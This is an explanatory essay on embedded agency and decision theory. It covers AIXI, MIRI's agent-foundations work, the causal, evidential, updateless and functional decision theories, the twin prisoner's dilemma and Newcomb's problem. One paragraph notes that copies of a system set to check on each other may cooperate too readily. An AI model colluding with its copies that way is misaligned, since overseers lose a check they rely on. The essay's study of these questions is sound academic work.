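# Embedded agency and decision theory as a way to understand intelligence and optimisation

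## Agents outside and inside their environments

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its actions will lead to. In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, firm, chess program or robot. The standard models put the agent outside the world it acts on, much as a player sits outside a video game. Real agents, however, are physical parts of the environment they model and act on, which researchers call embedded agency.

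Standard theories of rational choice can fail when the agent is part of its environment. Some researchers therefore study dilemmas, fully specified decision problems designed to test these theories. They hope the failures will show what is missing from current concepts of intelligence and optimisation (steering the world into a small set of outcomes that rank high by some standard). They are not trying to recommend a particular decision theory for engineers to build into an AI system, though people often mistake this for their aim.

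The work belongs to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. Much of it was earlier called "highly reliable agent design". A good part of it began on LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, started in February 2009. *Timeline of decision theory* describes the forum as the centre of discussion about the newer decision theories in the following years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky is a researcher, also took up the subject. The reading list on MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page includes technical reports from 2015 on logical uncertainty, realistic world-models and self-improving agents. Another source, from academic computer science, was the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which Marcus Hutter first set out in 2000.

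### Choosing by expected utility

A woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She is the agent, and her environment is whatever she acts on and gets information from, including the sky, the street and the forecast on her phone. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible observation, such as "take the umbrella if the forecast gives more than a 20 per cent chance of rain, and otherwise leave it".

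Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. Suppose walking dry with free hands is worth 10 to her, carrying the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and getting soaked is worth 0. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. At a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has 8, so she takes it. At 20 per cent the two are equal, which is why her policy switches there.

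The sum requires a probability for each outcome under each action. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) call choosing this way Savage decision theory and observe that it takes those probabilities as given. This is harmless in the umbrella example because rain does not depend on who is carrying an umbrella, and nothing about the weather reveals what she will decide.

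### AIXI, an agent outside its environment

The woman with the umbrella already knows how rain works. An agent without such knowledge has to learn as well as choose, and Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that does both. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the interaction as a series of cycles. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a percept made up of an observation and a numerical reward, and the next cycle begins, up to some large fixed lifetime. In simplified form, AIXI follows the policy

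$$\pi^{*} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q \text{ fits the history}} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(q,\pi)$$

Here *q* is a computer program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. Each program is one guess about what the environment is, and AIXI considers every program that a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer able to run any program) could run. The condition under the summation sign keeps only the programs that, given the agent's past actions, would have printed exactly the percepts the agent has received. AIXI learns only by eliminating the programs that fail this condition.

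The factor 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> weights each guess *q* by its program's length in bits, ℓ(*q*). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program of 100 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 110. This applies Occam's razor, since every surviving guess keeps some weight but simple ones count most. *R*(*q*, π) is the total reward the agent would collect from now until the end of its life if *q* were the environment and it followed policy π. The sum is an expected utility, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the choice, and "arg max" selects the policy with the largest sum. Hutter writes out the same choice cycle by cycle, alternating a maximum over each action with an average over each percept.

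Scaled-down approximations do learn. Hutter reports one that picked up tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats the theory as the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit. It rests, however, on strong assumptions:

- Agent and environment touch only through fixed channels, actions going out and percepts coming in. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models them as two machines that share an input tape and an output tape, each with a private work tape closed to the other.
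- The environment is a function of the actions. Feed a sequence of actions into the program *q* and exactly one sequence of percepts comes out.
- The true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Theorists call this realizability, or a "grain of truth".
- Computation is free. AIXI is only limit-computable: an algorithm can approach its choices ever more closely but cannot in general tell when it has arrived.
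- The agent never needs to model itself. AIXI's own computation appears in none of its hypotheses, and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

A dualistic agent stands outside its environment and exchanges only fixed inputs and outputs with it. This picture is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, and Everitt and colleagues think this is why it is so common in AI research.

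### The embedded agent

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and presses only the buttons. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he doesn't need to think about his own brain. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. The text first came out in 2018, and MIRI dates a substantial revision to August 2020.

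Unlike Alexei, Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these complications as separate. An agent can improve itself because it has parts, and a world much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, which leave it without well-defined input and output channels.

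Copies are also the simplest case in which the channel assumption fails. Suppose there are two Emmys, with the same source code and the same experiences so far. Whatever one does, the other does as well, although no signal passes between them. The assumption also fails when the environment contains a predictor, which forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast, as in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues give the everyday example of employers who judge in advance whether an employee will be trustworthy, and add that someone predicting an AI system might be able to read its code.

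The next idea is that the environment is a function of the action. Alexei can ask what any button would do, but Emmy's action is itself a fact about her environment, and she may already know it. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and money is all she wants. If she understands her own workings well enough, she can foresee that she will take the ten. The probability that she takes the five is then zero, and the usual formula for what to expect *given* that she takes the five requires dividing zero by zero.

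Realizability fails when two AIXI agents share a world. AIXI is uncomputable and all of its hypotheses are computable, so, as *From AGI to ASI* points out, neither agent can consider a world that contains the other. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI still predicts almost as well as any computable predictor, in the sense that its total shortfall has a fixed bound. But the existing proofs that it acts well require the true environment to be among its hypotheses. Emmy is worse off than AIXI because she cannot store even one complete description of her world, which is bigger than she is.

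Models that assume unlimited computing power leave out logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not computed. Hutter remarks that perfect chess becomes trivial with unlimited computing power, because the rules already determine the value of every move. A physical player can know the rules perfectly and still be unsure whether a sacrifice wins. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assigns every logical truth a probability of one.

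The stock example of an agent failing to model itself is that AIXI might drop an anvil on itself, as *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI* puts it. None of AIXI's hypotheses include the machine that computes its choices, so its calculations leave out the possibility of smashing that machine.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent faces several problems different in kind from the one AIXI solves, so even a very good approximation to AIXI would not address them. They accept most of the defence that AIXI is an idealisation, that every theory idealises, and that real agents approximate it. They do not object to a model that nobody could run, provided it explains something about the systems people can run.

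Demski and Garrabrant sort these problems under four headings, which they regard as aspects of a single subject. Decision theory covers how an agent can pick the best action when outcomes are no longer a function of actions. Embedded world-models covers how a small agent can usefully represent a large world that includes the agent and its representations. They give the example of mapping an unfinished road when its builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Robust delegation concerns an agent that creates a more intelligent successor, or improves itself, and wants the result to keep serving its goals. Subsystem alignment concerns conflict within one agent. For example, an agent with some larger purpose might set up a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money, and the sub-agent might then pursue money at the expense of that purpose. The dilemmas fall mostly under decision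 theory, but they often involve the other three headings too.

### Letting AIXI predict its own actions

An obvious way to bring AIXI into its environment is to let it predict its own actions along with everything else. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail, and according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), nobody seems to have analysed it in detail. The paper calls the modified agent joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only percepts, while joint AIXI treats the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts as the output of one unknown process. When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that made this action likely, and therefore to their predictions.

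Joint AIXI chooses its actions by a maximisation that is not in its set of hypotheses, so its behaviour may not resemble anything it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter therefore examine the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Their negative result uses a very simple environment, in which each action is a 0 or a 1 and the percept that follows is a copy of it. There is an infinite sequence of actions for which the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this because the copying program is one of its hypotheses and has a fixed positive weight, so the probability of the correct percepts never falls below some constant. That sequence of actions must be uncomputable, meaning that no ordinary program could generate it.

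The positive result depends on rescaling the model's probabilities. Some hypotheses describe processes that may stop printing, so the raw model's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. If they are rescaled to add up to exactly one, the model's probability for the correct next percept tends to one in any deterministic environment, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction continues. The copying environment is deterministic, so the rescaled model learns it. It is an open question whether the result extends to environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

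None of this shows that joint AIXI fails, because the running agent would choose its own actions and might never produce the sequence that defeats it. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. The old assumption that it fails has been proved only for adversarial actions and the raw model. Wyeth and Hutter favour another repair, which widens the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of this repair for many interacting agents.

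### Four decision theories

Joint AIXI uses its own action as evidence about which world it is in. Philosophers have long disputed whether an agent should do this, and embeddedness makes the dispute hard to avoid. Everitt and colleagues give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which can be a way to procrastinate and also evidence that the air in the room is bad, even though the pictures don't affect the air. Savage's scheme requires a probability of bad air for each action, but it has no rule for whether that probability should change when the action is looking at cat pictures. The theories below differ on such questions.

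- Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best expected causal consequences. A CDT agent considering the cat pictures leaves its opinion of the air as it was, because looking at pictures does not change the air.
- Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action on condition of which things are expected to go best. An EDT agent treats its urge to click as a bad sign about the air and, if it cares about the air, counts that against clicking.
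- Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends what the agent would have committed itself to before making any observation. It compares whole policies by the agent's original beliefs and then does whatever the best policy prescribes for the observation that has actually come in.
- Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, recommends that the agent choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed, whether in its own body, in a copy or in a predictor's model of it. In the words of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the agent asks "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?"

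CDT and EDT come from academic philosophy. UDT goes back to Wei Dai, who posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong in August 2009, before the theory had its name. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's algorithm as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. Given an input, the algorithm looks for every point at which the universe calls it with that input, and returns the output that makes the whole program run the way it most prefers. This puts the agent inside its environment. It also leaves a large gap, because working out what follows from each output requires a way to handle logical uncertainty, and Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that can do this.

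Yudkowsky and Soares name Dai's post among the forerunners of FDT. It is hard to establish how much UDT and FDT differ. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), neither has a formal definition, although both seem intended to capture the same kind of dependence between choice and world. An embedded agent may also be unable to do what UDT requires. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the earlier self whose commitments the agent follows would have to foresee every possible situation, but an agent smaller than its world keeps running into possibilities it never thought of.

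## Stating which question a decision dilemma is meant to answer

People can agree on every detail of a dilemma and still talk past each other because they want it to answer different questions. A philosopher may want to know what a rational person would do, an engineer what software to write, and a theorist what "deciding" amounts to in a machine that somebody can copy. The two Emmys with the same source code are a simple case where these aims call for different answers.

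### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The two Emmys are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must press one of two buttons, *cooperate* or *defect*, and each wants only to leave with as much money as possible for herself. In the older version of the story, the players are prisoners under questioning, who cooperate with each other by staying silent and defect by confessing. The table shows what one Emmy receives. The same rules apply to the other, and both know them.

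| | The other Emmy cooperates | The other Emmy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Emmy cooperates** | $3 | $0 |
| **Emmy defects** | $4 | $1 |

CDT counts only what an action causes, and Emmy's button has no effect on the other room. Let *p* be the probability that the other Emmy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3*p* dollars on average, and defecting is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 dollars. Defecting is worth one dollar more whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends it. Both Emmys follow the recommendation, and each leaves with $1.

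EDT evaluates each action by the outcome expected given that action. If Emmy cooperates, so does her copy, and she gets $3. If she defects, she gets $1, so EDT recommends cooperating. FDT also recommends cooperating, but for a different reason. The same decision function runs in both rooms, so Emmy chooses as if she were setting its output in both, which again gives her $3 for cooperating and $1 for defecting. UDT recommends cooperating too, because a policy of cooperating does better than a policy of defecting when both Emmys follow it.

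EDT can recommend cooperating even when the copies are imperfect. Suppose the other player's choice matches Emmy's with probability *q*. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*, so EDT recommends cooperating whenever *q* is above two thirds. FDT has no such simple threshold, because its recommendation also depends on whether the match comes from a shared computation. *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* contains a guess that the logical link between two agents' choices probably weakens fast in complex, non-identical neural networks. If so, FDT would outperform CDT in only a narrow range of cases.

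### Five questions about one dilemma

At least five questions lie behind "What should Emmy do?":

- What makes a decision rational?
- Which procedure should an agent follow when it decides?
- Which agents should we build?
- How will advanced AI systems in fact decide?
- What are deciding and optimising?

Academic decision theory mostly concerns what makes a decision rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative question as which criteria an agent's preferences and similar attitudes should satisfy in any circumstances. CDT and FDT disagree about the twin dilemma. A defender of CDT grants that pairs of cooperators leave richer, but replies that neither Emmy could affect which button the other pressed, and that defecting paid a dollar more either way. A defender of FDT takes the cooperators' success as the evidence that they chose well. *On Functional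 Decision Theory* sets out the argument that we should regard choosing a certain way as rational because agents who choose that way fare better. The defender of CDT rejects that inference. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, CDT is the dominant theory among people who work on decision theory, so most of them have not seen the $1 outcome as a refutation.

Now suppose Emmy accepts CDT's account of rationality and is choosing a procedure to follow from now on. If she hasn't been copied yet, the copy will inherit whatever procedure she adopts. A cooperative procedure would cause both Emmys to cooperate and earn her $3, while a defecting one would earn her $1, so by CDT's own standard she should adopt a procedure that cooperates with future copies. If she was copied yesterday, changing her procedure won't affect the copy, so CDT implies that she should defect. Oddly, in the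 first case CDT implies that it is rational for her to adopt the cooperative procedure but irrational to act on it when the time comes to press the button.

A manufacturer deciding which agents to build faces a different question from either Emmy. If it owns both agents and keeps their winnings, two cooperators earn it $6, two defectors $2, and one of each $4. CDT, EDT and FDT all advise it to build cooperators, because the design decision causes what happens in both rooms. But this advice depends on what the manufacturer wants, since an outcome that is good for the agents can be bad for the people who build them. The police in the older story would rather have prisoners who confess, and anyone who uses two copies of a system to check on each other has reason to worry about copies that cooperate too readily.

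The payoff table is even less help in predicting how advanced AI systems will decide. That depends on how developers train the systems, what the systems learn about their copies, and whether the systems later change their own reasoning. One answer in the forum discussion *Why is research into decision theories relevant to alignment?* is that effectiveness serves many different goals, so studying highly effective ways of deciding gives a preview of how advanced systems will reason. *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* predicts more specifically that theories such as FDT will probably not be part of the core logic of early human-level systems, but that a system might discover and adopt one as it grows beyond human intelligence. Both are conjectures about machines, and if philosophers settled what rationality requires, that would not change whether either is true.

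Designing agents and forecasting their behaviour are easy to confuse, since a good theory of agents might help with both. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, credit Demski with separating the two and state the difference in logical terms. To build agents from the ground up, researchers need a theory that lets them understand and predict at least one advanced system. Forecasting is much more demanding because the theory must work for every advanced system, including those that other people build by methods nobody understands.

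When the question is what deciding and optimising are, the twin dilemma is interesting because of how CDT reaches its recommendation. CDT gives weight to cases in which one Emmy cooperates and the other defects. These cases make up half the table, but they cannot happen when identical copies are in identical situations. Yet Emmy has to consider some outcome of the action she does not take, so she needs to know what to suppose about her copy when she supposes that she herself acts differently. Answering this requires more than a recommendation to cooperate. It requires an account of counterfactuals (claims about what would happen if something that is not the case were the case) that still makes sense when the same computation is running in two places.

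So someone who accepts CDT can consistently believe that defecting is rational, that Emmy should have become a cooperator before the copying, that a manufacturer should build cooperators, and that nobody knows what a real AI system would do. They can also agree with a follower of FDT that existing models poorly describe what Emmy does when she deliberates.

### What Bensinger and Dai want from the research

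Rob Bensinger of MIRI has tried several times to explain which of these questions his colleagues are asking. In *Comment on decision theory* (2018), he wrote that MIRI worked on decision theory because counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination were confusing, and the confusion pointed to gaps in the best current understanding of good reasoning. He denied that the purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as broadly capable as a human) is "decision-theoretic", and added that he didn't know what that would involve.

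Bensinger compares decision theory with probability theory. Someone who knew no probability theory could still build a system that reasons well about uncertain things, given enough trial and error, as evolution did when it produced humans. But that designer would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which kinds of design were promising, predict from inspecting a design how safe or capable it would be, or trace a fault to its root cause. Bensinger thinks the same holds for counterfactual reasoning, which any AGI will have to do somehow. He adds that building a rocket looks nothing like discovering that gravity follows an inverse-square law, but knowing the law helps engineers a great deal.

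*Comment on decision theory* also includes a more mathematical statement by Nate Soares, the co-author of *Functional Decision Theory*. Soares describes the whole AI problem as that of finding an input that makes a certain function large:

$$f : Q \rightarrow \mathbb{R}$$

Here *Q* is the set of actions the AI system could take next, and *f* gives a real number for how good the universe is if the system takes that action. The system cannot just compute *f*, so it needs a way to handle logical uncertainty. It also needs the right reading of "if the system takes that action", which Soares says decision theory is meant to provide. In the twin dilemma, for example, if the copy's choice changes with Emmy's, *f*(cooperate) = 3 and *f*(defect) = 1. If the copy's choice is held fixed at defecting, *f*(cooperate) = 0 and *f*(defect) = 1. A perfect optimiser will cooperate if given the first function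 and defect if given the second, and getting better at finding maxima would not help it work out which function is the right one.

By 2021 Bensinger was describing the aim of highly reliable agent design as "a deeper, more general, and less brittle understanding of intelligence and optimization" (quoted by Rice and Manheim). This is the question of what deciding and optimising are, in almost the same words. The assumptions he wants to remove include free computation and fixed channels, both of which AIXI also makes.

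Bensinger wants the work to help people who build AI, and he hopes they will be able to aim at narrow design targets and understand what they are doing. He denies only that the research is supposed to end in a decision theory for them to install. In 2019 he went further and wrote that the main reason for the work had never been a fear that people would wrongly believe in CDT and build it into an AI system.

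"Never" may be too strong for the field as a whole. Dai has recalled a different worry from the early days of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute: people had to solve decision theory fully before building AGI, because otherwise the system might give in to threats or fail to cooperate with other AI systems. *Desiderata for decision theory* likewise treats decision theory as a fundamental theoretical aspect of AI design that may take a long time to work out. So readers who thought the research was a search for the right theory to build into an AI had some basis for thinking so, though they were attributing to Bensinger an aim that others near him have had.

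Dai gave his own list of purposes in 2019, and *Why is research into decision theories relevant to alignment?* reproduces several of them. He hopes to learn about the nature of rationality and philosophy, including whether people can make real progress in decision theory and what kind of thinking they use when they do. He wants to understand how flawed decision procedures could make AI go wrong. He also wants progress on free will, logical uncertainty, reasoning about one's own place in the world, and the topics on Bensinger's list, and he mentions firmer foundations for human rationality.

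Dai wants to find out how a system could keep discovering and repairing its own mistakes, much as someone who has to factor a large number does better to look for an algorithm than to start dividing by hand. He does not expect the research to supply a correct theory for a superintelligent system to run, because any theory that people devise might have a weakness that other agents can exploit. Nor does he expect it to show that a system is free of decision-theoretic flaws, because nobody has a formal definition of such a flaw to check a system against, and a definition might itself be flawed.

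Bensinger and Dai therefore both reject the idea that decision theorists are writing a specification for AI systems. Bensinger is more hopeful, since he expects a clearer theory to make these systems easier to design and inspect. Dai doubts that human researchers will settle the theory in the foreseeable future, but several of his reasons for studying it would hold even if they didn't.

### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

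Much of the remaining confusion arises because the name of a decision theory can refer to either a criterion of rightness or a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes a decision rational, whatever process produced it. A decision procedure is the process or algorithm an agent uses to reach its decisions. As a criterion, CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected gain in value. As a procedure, CDT is an algorithm whose outputs always meet that condition.

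The distinction is familiar from ethics. A doctor may believe that the right treatment is whichever does the most good, and still do more good by following a checklist than by working out the consequences for each patient. *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* quotes an exchange in which one side takes a similar view of reasoning in general. On this view, there may be one correct model of good reasoning, but no single rule comes close to it in practice, so people do best with a collection of tricks, such as taking more small risks.

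In 2019 a critic told Bensinger that philosophers who argue about CDT mostly have the criterion in mind, while people in AI safety mostly have the procedure in mind. One contributor to *Why is research into decision theories relevant to alignment?*, for example, defines a decision theory, in applied AI terms, as the algorithm an agent uses to compute its next action. The difference matters because accepting CDT as a criterion is no reason to build agents that follow it as a procedure. By CDT's own standard we should build whatever has the best effects, and the manufacturer of the two Emmys gets the best effects by building agents that cooperate. The philosopher William MacAskill made a related argument that if Yudkowsky and Soares were proposing a procedure in *Functional Decision Theory*, it was odd for them to compare it with CDT and EDT as though all three were rivals.

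Bensinger replied that he too was mainly interested in the criterion. He and his colleagues chose the name "functional" over "algorithmic" because they cared about which outputs an agent gives in which situations, not how it computes them. But he thought philosophers should try harder to write algorithms that satisfy their criteria, because trying to do so had often shown what a criterion implies and had helped with neighbouring problems such as logical uncertainty. He took the strange recommendations of CDT and EDT as a sign that people have misunderstood basic things even about the criterion.

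Bensinger also denied that FDT's supporters overlook the distinction, since one of their main complaints against CDT depends on it. A CDT agent that can modify itself will replace CDT with a rule that depends on when the change was made. It will cooperate with copies made after the change and treat copies made before it as independent. Bensinger found this cutoff arbitrary. He imagined a woman who switches to the new rule at twenty and then has to coordinate with other voters. She will consider similarities between her thinking and theirs that arose the summer after her birthday, but ignore those that arose the summer before. The critic doubted this example because changing herself doesn't affect the other voters, so she would have no causal reason to consider either kind of similarity. Bensinger's description does fit the twin dilemma, where the change affects the other player through the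 copying.

Bensinger and the critic disagreed about how much it counts against a criterion if, by its own standard, people should stop using it. Bensinger considered this a serious defect, made worse by the awkwardness of the rule that replaces CDT. The critic saw it as some evidence against CDT but thought UDT had a worse problem, because a decision can count as rational by UDT's criterion even when the agent knows for certain that it makes things worse. Derek Parfit had argued long before, in *Reasons and Persons*, that a theory can be true even if it implies that people should not believe it. The critic admitted to having little beyond intuition to offer against Bensinger's view, and it is hard to see what else could settle the matter.

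This dispute matters very little to people who build things. When the question is what to build, the rival criteria give the same answer to most dilemmas. For example, they all imply that a manufacturer of twins should make them cooperate. They may give different answers when a system's choice is linked to the choices of agents that its builders did not help make. The critic concluded that AI researchers had little need of the academic literature, and also doubted that normative claims could reveal much about how decision-making works.

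There may be no correct criterion of rational choice. In a 2018 remark that Rice and Manheim quote, Demski said he did not think there was a true decision theory "out there in the world", or a true notion of intelligence. He works on agent foundations because he remains confused about what people use those words to describe. If he is right, the question of what makes Emmy's choice rational has no answer, but the impossible cells in CDT's calculation still need explaining.

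### Theories that explain and theories that advise

In *The End of Decision Theory*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that decision theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider decides, and that it is valuable because this helps explain how real people behave, not because it helps anyone decide. He thinks we should not imitate these deciders, because much of what they do makes sense only given how they differ from us. But sometimes the differences are small enough to ignore in an explanation, and then the theory is useful.

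Weatherson and Bensinger both want understanding rather than advice, but Weatherson looks for cases where the idealisation fits well enough to explain something, while researchers in Bensinger's tradition look for cases where it doesn't fit, such as the twin dilemma. Under this idealisation, nobody else's choice depends on the decider's. That is harmless when the decider is a woman with an umbrella, but it's a bad way to idealise a program that has a copy.

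Economists have long separated some of these questions. *How not to do decision theory* deals with "positive" rather than normative decision theory, which places it in the part of economics that explains and predicts. The philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes normative, constructive and descriptive decision theory, which roughly match the questions of what is rational, what to build and how agents will behave. The question of what deciding is does not clearly fit any of his three categories.

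In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, José Luis Bermúdez argues that no single theory can guide action, assess choices and explain behaviour all at once. If utility measures how good outcomes really are, a theory can assess choices that nobody has faced before. But it cannot guide people's actions or explain them, because people have access to what is good only through their beliefs about it. If Bermúdez is right, the same feature that makes a theory good at one task may make it bad at another.

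### A test for reading a paper

To tell which question a dilemma is meant to answer, it is safer to look at what would make the paper's main claim false than to rely on its stated aim. The stated aim is often a poor guide because the terms "rational", "should" and "decision theory" appear in work of every kind.

| Question | What an answer looks like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a decision rational? | A condition that every rational choice meets | A choice that meets the condition and is clearly irrational |
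| Which procedure should an agent follow? | A method, and the agent who is to use it | Another method that serves that agent better, with the cost of thinking included |
| Which agents should we build? | A design, and the builders' aims | Another design that serves those aims better |
| How will advanced AI systems decide? | A forecast | Systems that behave differently |
| What are deciding and optimising? | A definition or a model | A decider that the model leaves out or describes inconsistently |

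For some works, it is easy to tell which question is being addressed. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, asks how future systems will behave, so a proof that a rational agent would avoid exploitation could not settle his question without some reason to expect those systems to be rational in that sense. *Desiderata for decision theory* is harder to classify because it lists desiderata for "a decision procedure or for a general theory of decision procedures", so a reader has to consider each item separately. *Functional Decision Theory* also combines the two questions. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as an account of rational choice, and much of their evidence is that agents who follow it end up better off. Someone designing an agent can use that evidence directly, but a philosopher who holds to CDT will first want an argument that ending up better off is what makes a choice rational.

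Another way to check which question a dilemma is meant to answer is to suppose that nobody will ever face it. The dilemma then no longer matters for forecasts about AI systems or for most advice about what to build. It can still reveal an inconsistency in a model of choice, because a model that covers every possible decision has to cover that one too.

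## Building dilemmas that remove one assumption at a time

A researcher can find where a model of decision-making fails by starting with an ordinary choice that the dualistic model handles well, such as whether to take an umbrella, and changing one thing about how the agent is connected to its environment, as in a controlled experiment. Everything else stays simple. The agent wants only money and knows the rules and the probabilities. If the standard theories then disagree, or give advice that predictably loses money, the change is probably responsible.

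### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known dilemma of this kind in 1969, and philosophers are still working on it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) is a recent paper on it.

Emmy stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already forecast her choice, set up the boxes and left. It put the million in box B if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whichever choice she makes, the predictor foresaw it with probability *p*.

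| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Emmy takes only box B** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Emmy takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT treats her choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If she takes only box B, it is full with probability *p*. If she takes both, it is full with probability 1 − *p*. The expected values are therefore

$$E(\text{only B}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

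$$E(\text{both}) = 1{,}000\,p + 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p) = 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

Taking only box B has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000*p* is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when *p* is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

The accuracy threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one, so it would rise to 0.75 if box A held $500,000. Most versions of the story have a nearly infallible predictor, but with the original prizes EDT would give the same advice if the predictor were only slightly better than chance.

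CDT recommends taking both boxes because the predictor has gone and nothing Emmy does now can change what is in box B. If *q* is the probability that box B is full, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000*q* dollars, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes dominates taking one, because it does better in every column of the table. A good predictor foresees this reasoning, so followers of CDT usually find box B empty and leave with $1,000.

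Dominance arguments depend on a rule that the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives for drawing up such tables: the states in the columns must be independent of the acts in the rows. Without this rule, a student could argue that she should not study for her exam, because she will either pass or fail, and in both cases she would rather have spent the week at the beach. Her argument fails because studying affects whether she passes. Emmy's choice does not affect what is in box B, but it is strong evidence about it. The contents are therefore causally independent of her choice but probabilistically dependent on it, and the argument for taking both boxes works only if causal independence is enough.

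Yudkowsky and Soares argue that dominance cannot decide between the theories, because each has its own version of it. CDT holds the prediction fixed while Emmy's choice changes. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 when adding 6,288 and 1,048, while the sum is still 7,336. If we instead hold fixed that the prediction almost always matches the choice, switching from one box to two makes Emmy poorer. This also limits what they can claim for FDT, since their version of dominance assumes FDT's view of what else changes when Emmy's choice does.

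FDT gives the same $990,000 and $11,000 as EDT, but uses the same reasoning that leads it to recommend cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two dilemmas have the same structure, with the predictor's model of Emmy in the twin's role.

Newcomb's problem removes the assumption that an agent is connected to the world only through its own output. Everitt and colleagues say that the predictor creates an "information link" between the action and a hidden state of the environment. CDT and FDT then differ on what Emmy controls. According to CDT, she controls her movements and whatever they cause, while according to FDT, she controls the output of a function, including its output inside the predictor's model. EDT does not depend on what she controls, because it evaluates her choice only by what that choice indicates.

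### Transparent Newcomb

In Gary Drescher's version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if it expects Emmy to take only that box *when she sees that both boxes are full*. She walks in and sees the million dollars.

CDT recommends taking both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT now agrees, because Emmy can see that box B is full and her choice is no longer evidence about its contents. Predictors can foresee this, so followers of either theory nearly always find box B empty.

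The predictor responds to the part of Emmy's policy that covers what she would do if she saw two full boxes, even if she never sees them. With a perfect predictor, her four possible policies have the following outcomes.

| If box B is full, she takes | If box B is empty, she takes | What she finds | What she leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | Both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Only B | Only B | Full | $1,000,000 |
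| Both | Both | Empty | $1,000 |
| Both | Only B | Empty | $0 |

CDT and EDT both recommend that Emmy take both boxes when she sees that box B is full, but no policy earns $1,001,000 if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, a few people do earn that much. Suppose Emmy takes both boxes whenever box B is empty. A policy of taking only box B when it is full is then worth an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A policy of taking both when it is full is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. FDT recommends the more valuable policy, which means leaving the $1,000 behind even when Emmy can see the million.

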